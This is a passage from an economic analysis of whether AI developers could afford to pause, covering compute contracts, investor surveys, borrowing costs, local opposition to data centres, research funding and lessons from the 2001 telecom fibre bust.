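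This example shows how rivalry and contracts interact. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year and spends 60 on compute and 20 on everything else. If it pauses alone, it loses 30 of revenue as customers move to rivals. If everyone pauses, it keeps its revenue. In either case, its compute needs fall by 20, but it can save that money only if its contracts are flexible. The table shows its yearly profit.

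| | Fixed contracts | Flexible contracts |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses alone | −10 | 10 |
| Everyone pauses | 20 | 40 |

Pausing while its rivals continue costs the developer 30 under either type of contract, and fixed contracts cost it 20 whether or not its rivals pause. It makes a loss only when it bears both costs. An agreement between developers to pause together would therefore make a pause affordable even for one with heavy commitments, as long as customers kept paying for existing models.

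Anthropic's own figures suggest that rivals are a bigger problem for a long pause than its fixed payments. Models less than six months old recently brought in over 80% of its revenue, and after six months without a release it would have none. Much of that revenue would then be at risk unless other developers had also paused, leaving customers with no newer models to switch to. The fixed payments would determine how long Anthropic could survive the loss. Before it sold any shares to the public, it had enough cash to cover nearly two years of its near-term payments, so it could have lasted a good while.

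Shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic's managers to end a pause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest, elects most of the directors. Investors have more influence when Anthropic needs new money.

AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's essay appeared, but Anthropic still sold shares in November at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Investors may not have expected the slowdown to happen. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had already contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration.

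### When investors want less spending

In early 2026, OpenAI briefly slowed down for financial reasons, at least in its plans. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* reports that the company cut its planned compute spending from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion as it tried to reassure investors. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately worried that it might be unable to pay for future compute contracts if revenue grew too slowly, according to people cited in Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. She and Altman publicly denied any disagreement about buying compute.

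Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI's planned compute spending had risen again, to $856 billion, five months after the company gave investors the $600 billion figure. Over the same period, its forecast of the cash it would use fell to $278 billion. Investors had wanted enough revenue to justify the spending, and OpenAI increased the plan once it expected more revenue.

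Investors became more worried again in the autumn. Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November 2026, and 169 of them, managing $461 billion, answered its global questions. Within six months, 52% expected a large cloud company to announce a spending cut, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points.

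The managers had also acted on their worries. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that the net share holding more technology stocks than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12% in a month, the steepest fall since June 2006. An index of chip makers' shares had lost 27% since early October.

Still, the 52% is weak evidence of an industry-wide fall. If five companies each had an independent 14% chance of announcing a cut, the chance that at least one would do so would be 53%. A manager could therefore expect a cut while thinking that each company would probably avoid one. An announced cut also needn't mean a shortage of money, since Microsoft has already lowered a forecast because suppliers delivered late.

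A similar warning a year earlier had little effect. In November 2025 the bank titled its survey note "Slow down, hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies), according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. The five largest builders then more than doubled their quarterly spending. Investors are more worried now than in 2025, when 29% still wanted higher capital spending, but Amazon and Alphabet plan to spend considerably more in 2027.

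Some forecasters and customers are also more optimistic. Morgan Stanley called 2027 "the year to embrace risk", according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*, and Goldman Sachs expected American shares to rise by 17% in a year. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But the survey ended in July, before share prices fell in the autumn, and a customer's budget can change faster than a data centre lease.

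### What borrowing costs

Credit conditions differ much more between companies than the survey suggests. The rates below come from ServerNews (2026), except Anthropic's, which thezvi reports. They apply to debts of different lengths and currencies, so small differences mean little.

| Borrower | Interest rate or yield |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, in euros | 3.7–5.25% |
| Microsoft | 4.85–6.35% |
| Anthropic, junior debt | About 8.5% |
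| CoreWeave | Up to 15% |

CoreWeave issued its bonds at 9.67%. Their yield has since risen, which means that investors will now buy them only at a lower price and that new borrowing would probably cost CoreWeave more too. Amazon arranged a credit line of about $80 billion to pay for equipment deliveries between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. The largest companies can still borrow cheaply, so smaller cloud providers' projects are likely to stop first.

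Higher interest rates also add more to the cost of assets that are paid off over a longer period. A firm that borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays about $231 million a year at 5% interest and $298 million at 15%, or 29% more. If it borrows the same amount for a building and repays it over 20 years, the same rise in interest doubles its yearly payment from about $80 million to $160 million. A credit squeeze would therefore discourage new sites more than new chips for existing ones.

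A funding shortage would affect developers through their suppliers. If the small cloud providers behind some of Anthropic's contracts couldn't raise money, Anthropic would slow down without having decided to.

Customer demand will largely decide whether lenders get their money back. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that for the planned data centres to cover their costs, the number of tokens customers pay for has to roughly double every year for four years, and prices for the best models have to hold up. The estimate assumes that the amount of data moved through a chip's memory for each token falls by 30% a year, so doubling the number of tokens increases the total data moved by only 40%.

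If efficiency improves by only 15% a year, growth of about 60% would be enough. Efficiency gains help customers but make the buildings harder to fill, unless lower costs bring in enough extra use. Matsuoka gives a crash a 25% chance, which is his own judgement rather than a result of the model. He thinks capacity due in 2028 and 2029 is the most exposed, and companies are deciding on those projects now.

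### Voters and building sites

Political opposition, like a lack of money, can stop construction. On 3 November 2026, Texans elected Gina Hinojosa governor, and she has called for an immediate moratorium on data centre development. *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, adds that Democratic wins in other states, including Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, could expose half of the AI data centre additions proposed in the country to stricter local scrutiny.

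The research group Data Center Watch found that local opposition had already disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. "Disrupted" can mean a short delay, so much of that money may still go into construction. Two days after the vote, OpenAI published promises, including one that residents wouldn't pay for its data centres' electricity. The company said it had planned the promises before the election, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, accepted that some projects might be late.

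Hinojosa would probably need the legislature's support to turn her call into a statewide ban. A moratorium on new development wouldn't necessarily affect sites already in operation, such as the one in Abilene where OpenAI trained Astra. Their owners could keep adding capacity by replacing chips. By Matsuoka's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips move about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100, so an owner could more than double a site's output for some kinds of inference without a larger grid connection, although older halls might need new cooling.

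A ban on new sites would hurt developers that were counting on growth but could help the owners of existing sites by making compute scarcer. It could also release developers from contracts that depend on permits.

### What less money would do to research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that if growth in compute slowed, progress would depend more on better algorithms. By the estimates used earlier, compute for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year and better algorithms have added about another 2.8-fold, for a combined 14-fold. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the total would be 4.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms' share of progress would rise from 39% to 72%, but total progress would slow by almost half.

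If spending on AI slowed, algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need salaries, and compute to test their ideas. One argument against expecting a slowdown to help alternative approaches is that investors who lost faith in AI would cut funding for those too. The best-known start-ups pursuing alternatives depend on some of the same investors as the main approach, and Nvidia has backed several of these start-ups. If chip makers' profits fell, the alternatives could lose funding just as the case for them became stronger.

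OpenAI's difficulties in early 2026 are a small piece of evidence for this view. As it tried to control costs, it dropped projects such as the video generator Sora and concentrated on coding and business customers. A company short of money has reason to protect the products that earn revenue, and speculative research projects rarely earn any.

Compute contracts could make this worse by forcing budget cuts to fall on staff. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its budget on compute it can't cancel and 40% on staff and everything else. A 20% budget cut would then halve spending on staff and everything else. That is a poor way to shift research towards algorithms. AI agents might make up for some of the lost researchers. By mid-August, according to Fortune, the typical OpenAI researcher was already using more than $600 of compute a day to run them, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

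Much depends on why spending falls, because different causes push the price of compute in opposite directions.

| Cause | Price of compute | Likely effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders withdraw but customers still want more | Rises | Methods that save compute gain, and small firms lose funding |
| Customers want less | Falls | Existing chips become cheap to use, but most research budgets shrink |
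| Voters block new sites | Rises | Methods that save compute gain, and developers still have money to pay for them |

The view in the *International AI Safety Report* fits the third case best. If customers lost interest instead, researchers would have little reason to save compute, and developers with long contracts might choose methods that waste it.

### Unused fibre

The telecom bust of 2001 shows what can happen after a building boom ends. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, each carrying its own signal, so every cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By 2002, customers were using only a few per cent of the fibre, and Global Crossing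 and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, had filed for bankruptcy.

Before the telecom bust, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent their customers money to buy equipment, and they lost both the loans and the sales when the customers failed. Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic's leases carry a similar risk. Matsuoka also uses the telecom bust as a model for his crash scenario.

The cables remained usable after their owners went bankrupt. New owners bought them cheaply, and the low cost of sending data later helped companies such as YouTube and Netflix, which had not helped pay for construction. If AI followed the same course, the bust would ruin many investors but leave researchers and start-ups with cheap compute.

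The comparison with fibre has several limits. Most of the fibre had never been used when the crash came, whereas AI chips were heavily used in 2026, so a glut would require demand to fall or supply to overshoot it. Unused fibre also costs little to keep, while chips age quickly and use expensive electricity, so cheap compute might be available only briefly. Buildings and grid connections are more like fibre, but researchers can't do much with them without chips. Much of today's spending also comes from companies whose large profits from other businesses could carry them through a crash that would ruin a specialised cloud provider.

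The bust did much more harm to research on the network itself. Lucent shed most of its workforce, partly by selling and spinning off divisions, and research shrank at its Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor. Investors had little reason to fund better optical equipment while so much existing equipment sat unused. A glut of GPUs could similarly discourage investment in start-ups designing other kinds of chip. Although experiments with neural networks would become cheaper, it would be harder to build the hardware that a different paradigm might need.
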